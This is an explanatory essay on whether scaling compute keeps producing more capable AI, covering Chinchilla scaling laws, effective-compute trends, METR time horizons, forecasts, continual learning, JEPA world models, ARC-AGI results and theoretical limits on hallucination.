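Weather centres compute forecasts much faster than the weather happens. Chaos limits how far ahead the forecasts stay accurate, but this matters much less for training, since a pilot in a flight simulator needs realistic storms, whether or not those storms will ever happen. Organisms and economies are harder to simulate because nobody knows all the rules, so a simulator may not produce realistic cases.

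Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz who used to work on simulation, goes much further. "The only way to simulate the universe is to be the universe," he says in a clip that opens *I Called Out a16z Partner (Martin Casado) for Downplaying AI Capabilities*, by Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate programme about AI risk. Shapira takes him to mean that simulating even parts of the universe requires so much computation that no AI could become a superhuman engineer.

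This is plausible for perfect copies, since a computer inside the universe can't hold a complete description of the universe, itself included, and still have room to run it faster. But engineers don't need a perfect copy, just as brains don't need a complete model of their surroundings. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead from the positions, speeds and masses of a few bodies, and ignore almost everything else about them. AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, because a rough evaluation of a position often made it unnecessary to search further.

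Casado's point is much stronger for problems where nobody has found a good coarse model, such as predicting whether a new drug will harm the liver. These problems require experiments, but even a poor model can reduce the number needed. Suppose one candidate drug in 1,000 works, and a model can pick out a group in which one in 20 does. The average number of laboratory tests per success falls from 1,000 to 20, although each test still takes as long.

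## Whether more computing power keeps producing more intelligence

AI systems use computing power to learn from games, simulators or text, so the simplest plan for building a more intelligent one is to use more computing power. The best-known argument for this plan is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, who also co-wrote *Welcome to the Era of Experience*.

1. Computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Soon after a typical research project ends, researchers have vastly more of it.
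2. Building human knowledge into a system helps at first, but the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge can even get in the way.
3. Two general methods, search and learning, seem to keep improving however much computation they get.
4. So in the long run, general methods that exploit computation win by a large margin.

Sutton's evidence comes from four fields. The machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed the researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained expert knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed ways of finding edges and shapes.

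This is good evidence about which kinds of research tend to work best, but much weaker evidence about how much intelligence ten times more computation adds. The first premise could also stop being true.

Genewein and colleagues caution that simply giving brute-force search more computation fails in nearly every realistic domain, including chess. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking one move further ahead takes 35 times as much work, and ten times the computation extends the search by only about two-thirds of a move. Alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that can't affect the choice, at best cuts the factor from 35 to about 6, so the same tenfold increase extends the search by 1.3 moves. Evaluating positions well helps even more, which is how AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining far fewer positions.

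Sutton could accept most of this, since he wants systems that find good approximations for themselves. The disagreement is over whether people or learning systems will find the shortcuts. People invented alpha-beta pruning, whereas AlphaZero learned how to evaluate positions during training. If learning can find most of the shortcuts, more computation will find more of them, but otherwise progress will depend on people finding them.

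### The Chinchilla scaling law

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of one would have a loss of zero.

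Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because what people write is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the network's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of training text.

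Training a network with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6ND FLOP, so on a fixed budget a bigger network gets less text. Earlier researchers had advised developers with ten times the computation to make the network 5.5 times bigger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by about the same factor, a little over three. They tested this by training a model called Chinchilla with as much computation as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens to Gopher's 300 billion. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

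Their advice was good, but their fitted constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula.

| Constant | Original fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

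The original fit implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, though Chinchilla had used 20. Its margins of error were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs, and the team had done fewer than 500. One of the original researchers later explained that the fitting program had stopped too early because the team had averaged the errors instead of adding them up. The corrected fit gives a ratio of about 20.

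With the corrected constants, the formula shows what more computation buys, if developers divide it well between size and text.

| Training computation | Predicted loss | Loss above the floor, E |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's, about 6 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.974 | 0.157 |
| 10 times as much | 1.921 | 0.104 |
| 100 times as much | 1.886 | 0.069 |
| 1,000 times as much | 1.863 | 0.046 |

Each tenfold increase in computation removes about a third of the avoidable loss, so halving that loss takes about 50 times the computation. A loss of 1.974 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 7.2 equally likely tokens. Ten times the computation reduces that number to 6.8, and unlimited computation and text would reduce it to 6.2.

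The general pattern has held up well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio of training text to model size hardly depends on the budget, because α and β are nearly equal. The exact numbers are less dependable. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports that the best size for Gopher's budget is 40 billion parameters with one dataset and fitting method and 73 billion with another. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024), models trained on far more text than the formula recommends kept improving, but more slowly than it predicts.

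### Why lower error isn't the same as more intelligence

By the corrected formula, Gopher's loss should be about 2.00 and Chinchilla's about 1.97, a difference of only 0.03. Chinchilla still averaged 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of subjects, over 7 points higher than Gopher.

Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with intelligence. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the decisive step in an argument, and a better model raises the probability of getting it right from 1 per cent to 90 per cent. This would be an enormous improvement in reasoning, but it would lower the loss by only 0.00045. A model could lower its loss by more than that by learning more people's names.

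Smooth progress can also look like a sudden jump. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time finishes a 50-step task without a mistake about 8 per cent of the time. If its accuracy per step rises to 99 per cent, it succeeds about 60 per cent of the time. Genewein and colleagues note that some abilities that seemed to emerge suddenly in larger models may be effects of how researchers scored them.

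The scaling law reliably predicts how well a model will predict text, but that only loosely tracks ability. The lowest error the law allows, E, measures how unpredictable human writing is. It doesn't limit intelligence, because later training could make a model much better at proving theorems even if the model predicted text no better than before.

### Computation spent while answering

Developers can also spend computation after training, by letting a model write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers or by having it make many attempts and choosing one. Making many attempts works very well with a reliable checker. A model that solves a problem 5 per cent of the time has a 40 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts and a 99 per cent chance in a hundred, so going from a hundred attempts to a thousand adds almost nothing. Without a checker, developers can take the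 most common answer, but if the model's most likely answer is wrong, more attempts make them more likely to choose it.

Longer thinking and more training require very different amounts of computation. Each token of an answer takes about two operations per parameter, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 1.3 × 10^15 extra FLOP to think for 10,000 tokens instead of 1,000. Training with ten times Chinchilla's computation would take an extra 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP, as much as four billion of those longer answers. For a few hard problems, longer thinking takes far less computation. For a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, better training may take less overall, because it is done only once and improves every answer. This is also why many developers ignore the Chinchilla ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio gives the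 lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but that a smaller model with much more training takes less computation to run.

In 2025, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, used charts that OpenAI had published for an early reasoning model to compare the effects of more thinking time and more reinforcement learning. He estimated that 100 times more thinking per answer improved results as much as 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. If that holds generally, much of the recent progress has come from computation that companies must repeat for every answer.

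Rankings of models now also depend on thinking time. The blogger Zvi reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the combined index of the testing company Artificial Analysis only at its maximum setting. One setting lower, the top models are tied at 62.

### Ten times a year

Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute from three trends.

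- Hardware: the computation that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5 times a year for six decades.
- Spending: investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year for the past decade.
- Algorithms: the computation needed for a given result has fallen about threefold each year.

Multiplying the annual growth factors gives 11.25, which they round down to ten. Hardware and spending alone give 3.75, close to the fourfold annual growth in the computation used for the largest training runs.

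The algorithmic factor is the hardest to measure. Researchers usually take an old result, such as the accuracy that the network AlexNet achieved on ImageNet photographs in 2012, and work out how little computation is now needed to match it. More recent estimates for language models are as high as a factor of six a year. At that rate, effective compute grows by a factor of 22.5 a year, and after five years it is 32 times larger than it would be with a factor of three.

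There may not even be a single correct figure. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) calculates how much computation developers save by switching from the older advice on model size and training text to Chinchilla's. The saving depends on the computing budget, and above about 10^23 FLOP it follows a power law. An improvement that helps a company with a huge data centre a great deal may therefore be of little use to a university.

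Spending is easier to measure, but it is the riskiest factor to project. If it stopped growing, the other two factors would still multiply effective compute by 4.5 each year, as long as algorithms kept improving without bigger experiments.

### What the measurements show

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* puts models that took different tests on one scale by giving more credit for a good score on a harder test. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason before answering. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that progress became about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, roughly when companies began to concentrate on reinforcement learning.

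The index has risen in a nearly straight line while effective compute has grown exponentially, so each tenfold increase in compute has added about the same number of points. This is what one would expect if ability grew with the logarithm of compute. But the scale can't show whether a 14-point gain means as much at the top as it did lower down.

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, though GPT-5 was the more capable model. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the scaling argument, in which the largest training run always produces the most capable model, but weak evidence against the broader claim that more computing power produces more intelligence. OpenAI had found that using computation for reinforcement learning and longer thinking gave better returns at the time. Companies that have exhausted the easy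 gains from one use of computation can move their chips to another.

METR's time horizon has a more natural unit. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to a model's success rate at each task length. The horizon is the length at which the curve falls to 50 per cent. In METR's table of January 2026, it was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (METR later lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent). The horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time are about four months.

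A model with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours fails about half the time on tasks that would take a person two working days, so its work on them still needs review. If the odds of success halve whenever a task gets twice as long, this model's 80 per cent horizon is four hours and its 90 per cent horizon is under two. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* suggests that the 80 per cent figure is more useful for deciding which work needs no review.

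The best models are now too capable for the test to measure reliably. In spring 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. The test has only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, so a few lucky or unlucky results can change the estimate greatly. Suppose a model solves 25 of 31 tasks that take 12 hours each. Its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 66 to 95 per cent, which under the same rule about odds gives a horizon of anywhere from 24 to 220 hours. To measure the horizon properly, METR would need many much longer tasks and would have to pay people to do them for comparison.

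Results from late 2026 show continued but uneven progress. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. But Fable 5.1 led Astra by three points in software, according to Lee's breakdown by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Their successors, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, then took the top two places. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave these two and four other models real tasks from Epoch's office, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

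### What could stop the growth

At 20 tokens of text per parameter, a training run of C FLOP uses √(20C/6) tokens. Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP would require about 41 trillion tokens if all of that computation were used to learn from text. A widely cited 2024 estimate of the stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens, though the true figure could be several times larger or smaller. Training on all of that text would take 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, or 54 times as much as Grok 4. If training compute grows fourfold a year, developers would reach that level in about three years, in 2028.

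Developers have several ways around the shortage of text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that training on the same text up to about four times works nearly as well as training on new text. Four times as many tokens would support 16 times the computation, delaying the shortage by two years. Developers can also train a model on simulated experience or on its own best answers. Genewein and colleagues report that later training stages, including reinforcement learning on artificial tasks, have begun to use more computation than text prediction. Training repeatedly on a model's own unfiltered output makes models worse, so training on a model's own answers works only where developers have a way to separate good output from bad. The shortage therefore seems more likely to change how companies train models than to stop progress.

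**Power and chips.** The run that used all public text would need 3.6 million B200 chips working at 40 per cent of full speed for 100 days. The chips alone would draw about 3.6 gigawatts, the output of three or four large nuclear reactors. More efficient chips, a longer run or a "mixture of experts" (a network that saves computation by using only some of its parameters for each token) would reduce the power draw. Moving data between chips also slows the run, because processors sit idle until the data arrives. Solving this may take faster links or new kinds of hardware.

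**Money.** If an industry spent $500 billion a year and multiplied that by 2.5 every year, it would be spending about $120 trillion after six years, roughly the output of the world economy. Spending growth must therefore slow by the early 2030s at the latest, unless AI makes the economy itself grow much faster. For now, income is growing faster than spending. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8 times in the first part of 2026. Much of that growth came from Anthropic, and Todd asks whether the company can keep growing so fast now that it is large.

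In the scaling law, each step takes ten times as much computing power as the last and brings about two-thirds as much improvement. Reducing the loss by a hundredth of a point therefore takes about 15 times as much computing power as it did at the step before. Ord has emphasised this kind of arithmetic, and in a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum he expected "appreciable slowing" from 2027.

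However, the price of any fixed level of ability is falling fast. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a given test score has dropped by a factor of 5 to 13 a year since 2023. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, beats GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). A small drop in loss can also be worth a lot of money if it enables a model to do a job it could previously only almost do. Ord's point is strongest for companies that rely on more chips alone for progress, and weaker as long as algorithms keep improving.

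None of these obstacles seems likely to become a limit immediately. That fits METR's conclusion about Anthropic's next 12 months, although Globaia notes that METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times while working on the question. The five years after that are much less certain, mainly because of money.

### Why forecasters disagree

Forecasters disagree partly because they are predicting different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, discusses a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of all jobs, which also requires companies to adopt the machines. A year earlier, the median dates had been 2060 and 2164. Even with a single definition, rewording the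 question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who rely heavily on METR's trend, assumed in April 2026 that time horizons double every 4 to 4.5 months. They expect AI to take over the programming at AI companies around the end of this decade if the trend continues and AI speeds up its own development. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026 and doubling every four months, the horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in mid-2028. At the older rate of doubling every seven months, it would reach that length in spring 2030. Both dates are for a 50 per cent chance of success on tasks that a computer can mark.

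The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its panel of experts about a far more demanding target, AI that beats 90 per cent of professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. In its June 2026 results, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. Both dates are conditional on such AI arriving before 2100, which the median panellist gave an 80 per cent chance. Together, these figures imply only about a 40 per cent chance by 2050.

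The word "every" makes this condition much harder to meet. If there were 20 abilities, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of reaching the standard by some date, the chance of all 20 reaching it by then would be only 36 per cent. FRI's panel may still be too cautious, since FRI says recent test results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Different definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, who work in the same organisation and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. One reason is that no graph shows how much effective compute human-level AI needs. Suppose two forecasters at the end of 2026 both expect effective compute to grow tenfold a year for five years and then, once spending stops growing and algorithms improve more slowly, 2.25 times a year. One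 thinks human-level AI needs 10,000 times as much as today's systems have, so he expects it at the end of 2030. The other thinks it needs ten billion times as much. The first five years supply a factor of 100,000, but the remaining factor of 100,000 takes another 14 years, so she expects it in early 2046. A third forecaster might accept the same growth but give no date, because he thinks present methods lack something that more computation won't supply.

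## What present methods may lack

Critics who think more computing power won't be enough most often name five gaps that would remain: learning from little experience, learning on the job, understanding the physical world, adapting to new kinds of problem, and reliability.

### Learning from little experience

The learner driver's 50 hours of practice come to 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's system has driven more than 200 million miles on real roads, over 130,000 times as many, and Transformer notes that Waymo's cars may still drive in inexplicable circles. The ratio exaggerates the gap, because the system drove many of those miles with passengers, after it had already learned to drive. But there is a similar gap in language. A child has heard perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while Chinchilla learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, roughly ten thousand times as much.

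More computation can't simply make up for a lack of experience. In the Chinchilla formula, the error due to limited text depends only on the amount of text, so even an infinitely large network wouldn't remove it. This limit matters most where there is little to learn from, as with a rare disease or a machine that nobody has operated before.

The teenager's sixteen years of ordinary life, often cited as a head start, don't account for the difference. Even if she had spent every waking hour since birth at the wheel, she would have driven about 2.8 million miles, a seventieth of Waymo's total. Evolution is a better explanation, but it can't have passed on much information either. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet describes evolution as a very narrow channel that transmits only what affected survival and stayed true for a very long time. He thinks people are born with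 basic assumptions about objects, living agents, small numbers and space, and share most of them with other primates.

Our ancestors didn't drive, so evolution must have given the teenager mainly a good way of learning, along with those few assumptions, which explains the gap but doesn't close it.

A stronger reply is that training on text does for a language model what evolution did for us. The training is enormously wasteful, but it happens once, and afterwards the model can learn an invented notation from a few examples in its instructions. If we count only those examples, language models look much less wasteful. Developers hope simulators will supply the missing practice for physical skills.

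### Learning on the job

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) summarizes a language model's life cycle in four steps: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Once the model is frozen, conversations don't change its parameters. More training computation doesn't directly solve this problem, because a bigger model's parameters are frozen too.

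Developers can't simply keep training a network, because a network that learns something new tends to lose what it knew before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a tiny network has two parameters, w₁ and w₂, and its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. It has learned to answer 2 when the input is (1, 1), with both parameters at 1. Now it must learn to answer 3 when the input is (1, 0). Since w₂ doesn't affect that answer, training leaves it unchanged and raises w₁ to 3. The network now answers 4 to the old input. Setting w₁ to 3 and w₂ to −1 would have given both right answers, but training on the new example alone doesn't produce those values.

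Mixing old examples with the new ones, which researchers call replay, prevents much of the forgetting that new training causes. AI companies update their main models on around a trillion tokens at a time, according to *TFGN* (2026), which promotes its own method of learning without replay. But they wouldn't run an update that large to remember one customer's conversation. According to the paper, researchers have known about forgetting since the late 1980s and haven't solved it for large models without replay.

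In the brain, the hippocampus can take in something new without overwriting everything else. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares today's networks to the neocortex, which changes gradually. Language models have no equivalent of the hippocampus.

Developers mostly work around the freeze by giving the model more to read. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field largely treats continual learning as managing the context, the text a model has in front of it. The largest contexts now hold 2 to 10 million tokens. An agent that used 50,000 tokens on each job would fill a context of 10 million after 200 jobs, and would then have to drop or summarise the text from older jobs. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) compares several methods, including keeping the whole history, letting the model rewrite a page of notes at each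 turn, and adding lessons to a playbook after each task.

Such memories help less than one would expect. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which keeping recent history in the context beat several purpose-built memory systems. In another study, a language model repeatedly condensed an agent's notes. The notes were useful at first, but eventually made the agent worse than one with no memory. *Learning on the Job* (2026) cites measurements in which summarising lost 60 per cent of the facts and silently dropped some rules about how the agent should behave.

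*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests whether agents get better at a job. More than 50 experts wrote 120 five-level tasks from 89 professional roles, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. The best system passed 47.7 per cent of all levels and finished 23.3 per cent of the tasks. We can't tell from these two figures whether it learned poorly or was just unreliable. An agent with a 75 per cent chance of passing each level it reached, regardless of what came before, would pass about 46 per cent of all levels and finish about 24 per cent of the tasks.

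Other researchers want models to store what they learn in their parameters. MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* describes SEAL, a system in which a model writes its own study material from what it reads, chooses settings such as how fast to learn, and trains on that material. SEAL beat several simpler methods at absorbing facts from a passage and learning a skill from a few examples. The LessWrong post *Are we in a continual learning overhang* argues that if techniques for learning during use scale up, human-level AI may be closer than people expect. Companies also have reason to adopt these techniques slowly, because a model that learned from all its users would learn from malicious ones too, and safety tests done before its release would no longer apply to the model in use.

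### LeCun's alternative

Transformer reports that before he left Meta, Yann LeCun said making language models bigger would not be enough to reach human-level AI. He argues that text leaves out things few people bother to write down, such as that a plate moves when someone pulls the tablecloth, and that a four-year-old has already taken in at least as much data through her eyes as the largest language models have from text.

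Training a network to predict the next frame of a video, which seems the obvious remedy, is harder than training it to predict text. A language model can assign a probability to each of the roughly 100,000 possible next tokens, but there are too many possible next frames to list. If a pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), a network that must predict a single value does best by predicting grey (0.5), because its squared error is then always 0.25, compared with an average of 0.5 for predicting black or white. Predicting such averages makes the frame blurry. Newer video generators avoid the blur, but they still have to produce details that rarely affect what happens next, such as every leaf on a tree.

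LeCun's alternative is JEPA, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, which predicts a summary of what comes next. One network, the encoder E, turns the video so far, x, into a list of numbers. Another, the predictor P, uses this list and an action a to predict the list for the video that follows, y. Training reduces

‖P(E(x), a) − E′(y)‖²

where E′ is a copy of the encoder that changes more slowly. Since nothing has to redraw the leaves, the encoder can leave them out. The danger is that it leaves out everything. If both encoders gave the same list for every video, the predictions would be perfect and worthless. Using the slow copy is one way to prevent this, and another is to penalise lists that don't vary enough.

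A robot can plan with such a model by predicting the results of different actions and choosing the action whose result is closest to its goal. Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, then on only about 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. A robot using the model was able to move objects it had never seen. This suggests that watching video can replace much of the practice. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, hopes to extend the approach to planning in general. In theory that could include goals such as launching a product in a new market, though this is far more complex than moving a cup.

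### How well models understand what they see

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 522 questions about photographs and silent video clips. The questions include whether a car would fit between two parked ones and why somebody stops running after a bus. People answered 93.1 per cent correctly, GPT-6 Astra 53.6 per cent, and most models less than 40 per cent.

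The selection process favoured people. The team started with 3,466 questions and kept only those that every reviewer approved, which removed the ones people disagree on. That could explain why the human score is so high, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of 40 points.

In about 53 per cent of their mistakes, the models failed to see something correctly, such as a size or the direction somebody was facing. In another 41 per cent they failed to infer what the picture only implied, and just 5 per cent were errors of logic. Longer thinking therefore didn't reliably help. At the next higher thinking setting, Astra scored 14 points lower on questions about what had happened earlier. Tools helped more. On a subset of 388 questions, Claude Opus 5 improved from 30.8 to 51.3 per cent when it worked as an agent that could inspect the images, and the best agent, which used Astra, reached 59.3 per cent.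 But mistakes about depth, such as taking objects that overlap in a photograph to be side by side, fell only from 102 to 101 across the four agents.

LeCun would predict the trouble with depth, but the trend across models is evidence against him. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 23.5 per cent, Opus 5 scored 30.5 and Opus 5.5 scored 44.6, all within a few months. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 476*, argues that language models weren't supposed to be able to do such tasks without separate world models, so even their present scores count against the need for one. Clark co-founded Anthropic and has an interest in the answer, but the point is fair. If the scores keep rising at this rate, it will be hard to call LeCun's design necessary, though it may still prove more efficient.

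### Chollet's puzzles

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it already has, its built-in knowledge and its experience, into skill at tasks it wasn't prepared for. In simplified form, his measure is an average over many tasks of

how far the task is from anything seen before ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

for a given level of skill. If two systems reach the same standard at a new game, one after 10 rounds and the other after 10,000, the first is the more intelligent.

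His ARC-AGI tests are meant to hold prior knowledge constant. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill in every closed shape. People solve a typical task from the first version in about 30 seconds and one from the second in about five minutes.

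ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games without instructions, so a player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper in which the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the games, the score on each level is calculated by dividing the number of moves people need by the number the system needs, then squaring the result. A system that needs 20 moves where people need 10 scores 25 per cent, and one that needs 100 moves scores 1 per cent. A system with a very low score may therefore still have completed some levels.

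*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) gives the 2025 scores in the table below. The later scores come from the ARC-AGI-3 paper, Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | NVARC, winner of the 2025 competition | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.5, 2025 | 37.6% |
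| ARC-AGI-2 | Poetiq's system, built on Gemini 3 Pro, 2025 | 54% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | over 90% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026, standard setup | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026, provider's setup | 99.9% |

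GPT-5.6 Sol could solve nine-tenths of the older puzzles but scored under 8 per cent on the games. This may be partly because developers had trained their models, deliberately or not, on puzzles like the older ones. The foundation noticed that Gemini 3 used ARC's colour code (3 for green, for example) in its reasoning, although nobody had told it the code or mentioned ARC.

### Why Astra got two scores on one day

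Memory was the other part of the reason. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official test program discarded a model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its recent moves and short notes, but the program deleted the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

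ARC Prize therefore tested Astra in two ways. In the standard setup, used for every company, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider's setup also preserves the hidden reasoning and summarises long histories. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard setup and 99.9 per cent in the provider's, but with different reasoning settings. With both set to "max", the scores are 62.7 and 98.6. With reasoning switched off, they are 35.2 and 96.7. So most of the difference comes from how much of its earlier work Astra could retain.

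The standard setup is the fair way to compare models, and as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra's 62.7 should be compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8. The provider's setup is fairer for comparing models with people, since the human players kept their memories between moves. Chollet accepts general settings that every customer can use, but not programs written specially for the test.

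The claim that "humans can solve 100 per cent" of the games means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. OpenAI estimates from the official records that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games, though Alberto writes that people reliably score over 90.

With the provider's setup at "max", Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer moves, and admits it was wrong. At least on games of this kind, Astra learns from less experience than people do. The computation cost about $315 a game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers around $13 per attempt, plus $5 for each game they completed.

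Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that Chollet, before these results, thought any rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI. ARC Prize now calls Astra a step change but doesn't call it AGI. The foundation had announced at the launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so it hasn't changed its standard in response to the results. Its reason is sound, because the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. Critics had raised a similar objection to the whole series. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

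### Must machines be free of error?

In *The illusion of Generative AI, the insanity of massive bets on hyperscaling*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls for world models, better software verification and neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and logic. He has argued for decades that neural networks do well on inputs similar to their training examples but fail unpredictably on others. A language model keeps no separate record of facts to check its sentences against, so it produces false statements in the same way as true ones and just as fluently. More training makes the errors rarer but doesn't make them easier to spot.

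A small experiment supports the combination he recommends. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program with no neural network that solves 13 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for far less than a cent each. Combined with NVARC's neural network, it scored 31.5 per cent on the competition's leaderboard, compared with NVARC's 24 per cent the year before. But GPT-5.6 Sol's score of over 90 per cent suggests that a separate symbolic system isn't essential. Language models can also write exact programs themselves. In another ARC-AGI-3 setup, Astra wrote its own maze solver and a program to check its predictions against what happened in the game.

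Two proofs seem to show that some errors will always remain. One, in *Hallucination Is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024), uses the method behind Turing's proof about whether programs stop. It numbers the models and the questions, then defines the right answer to each question as something other than what the model with the same number gives. Every model on the list therefore gets at least one question wrong. The theorem is correct, but its questions are artificial, and if a computer can simulate a brain, the same argument applies to people.

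*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a more practical result about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. The share of such facts that appear exactly once in a text is a good estimate of the share that don't appear at all (Turing and Good discovered this in wartime codebreaking). So if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only learned to predict text should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. It could avoid those errors by answering "I don't know", but most exams discourage that. If wrong answers aren't penalised, guessing a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, and admitting ignorance earns none. If each wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise the expected score only for somebody more than 75 per cent sure.

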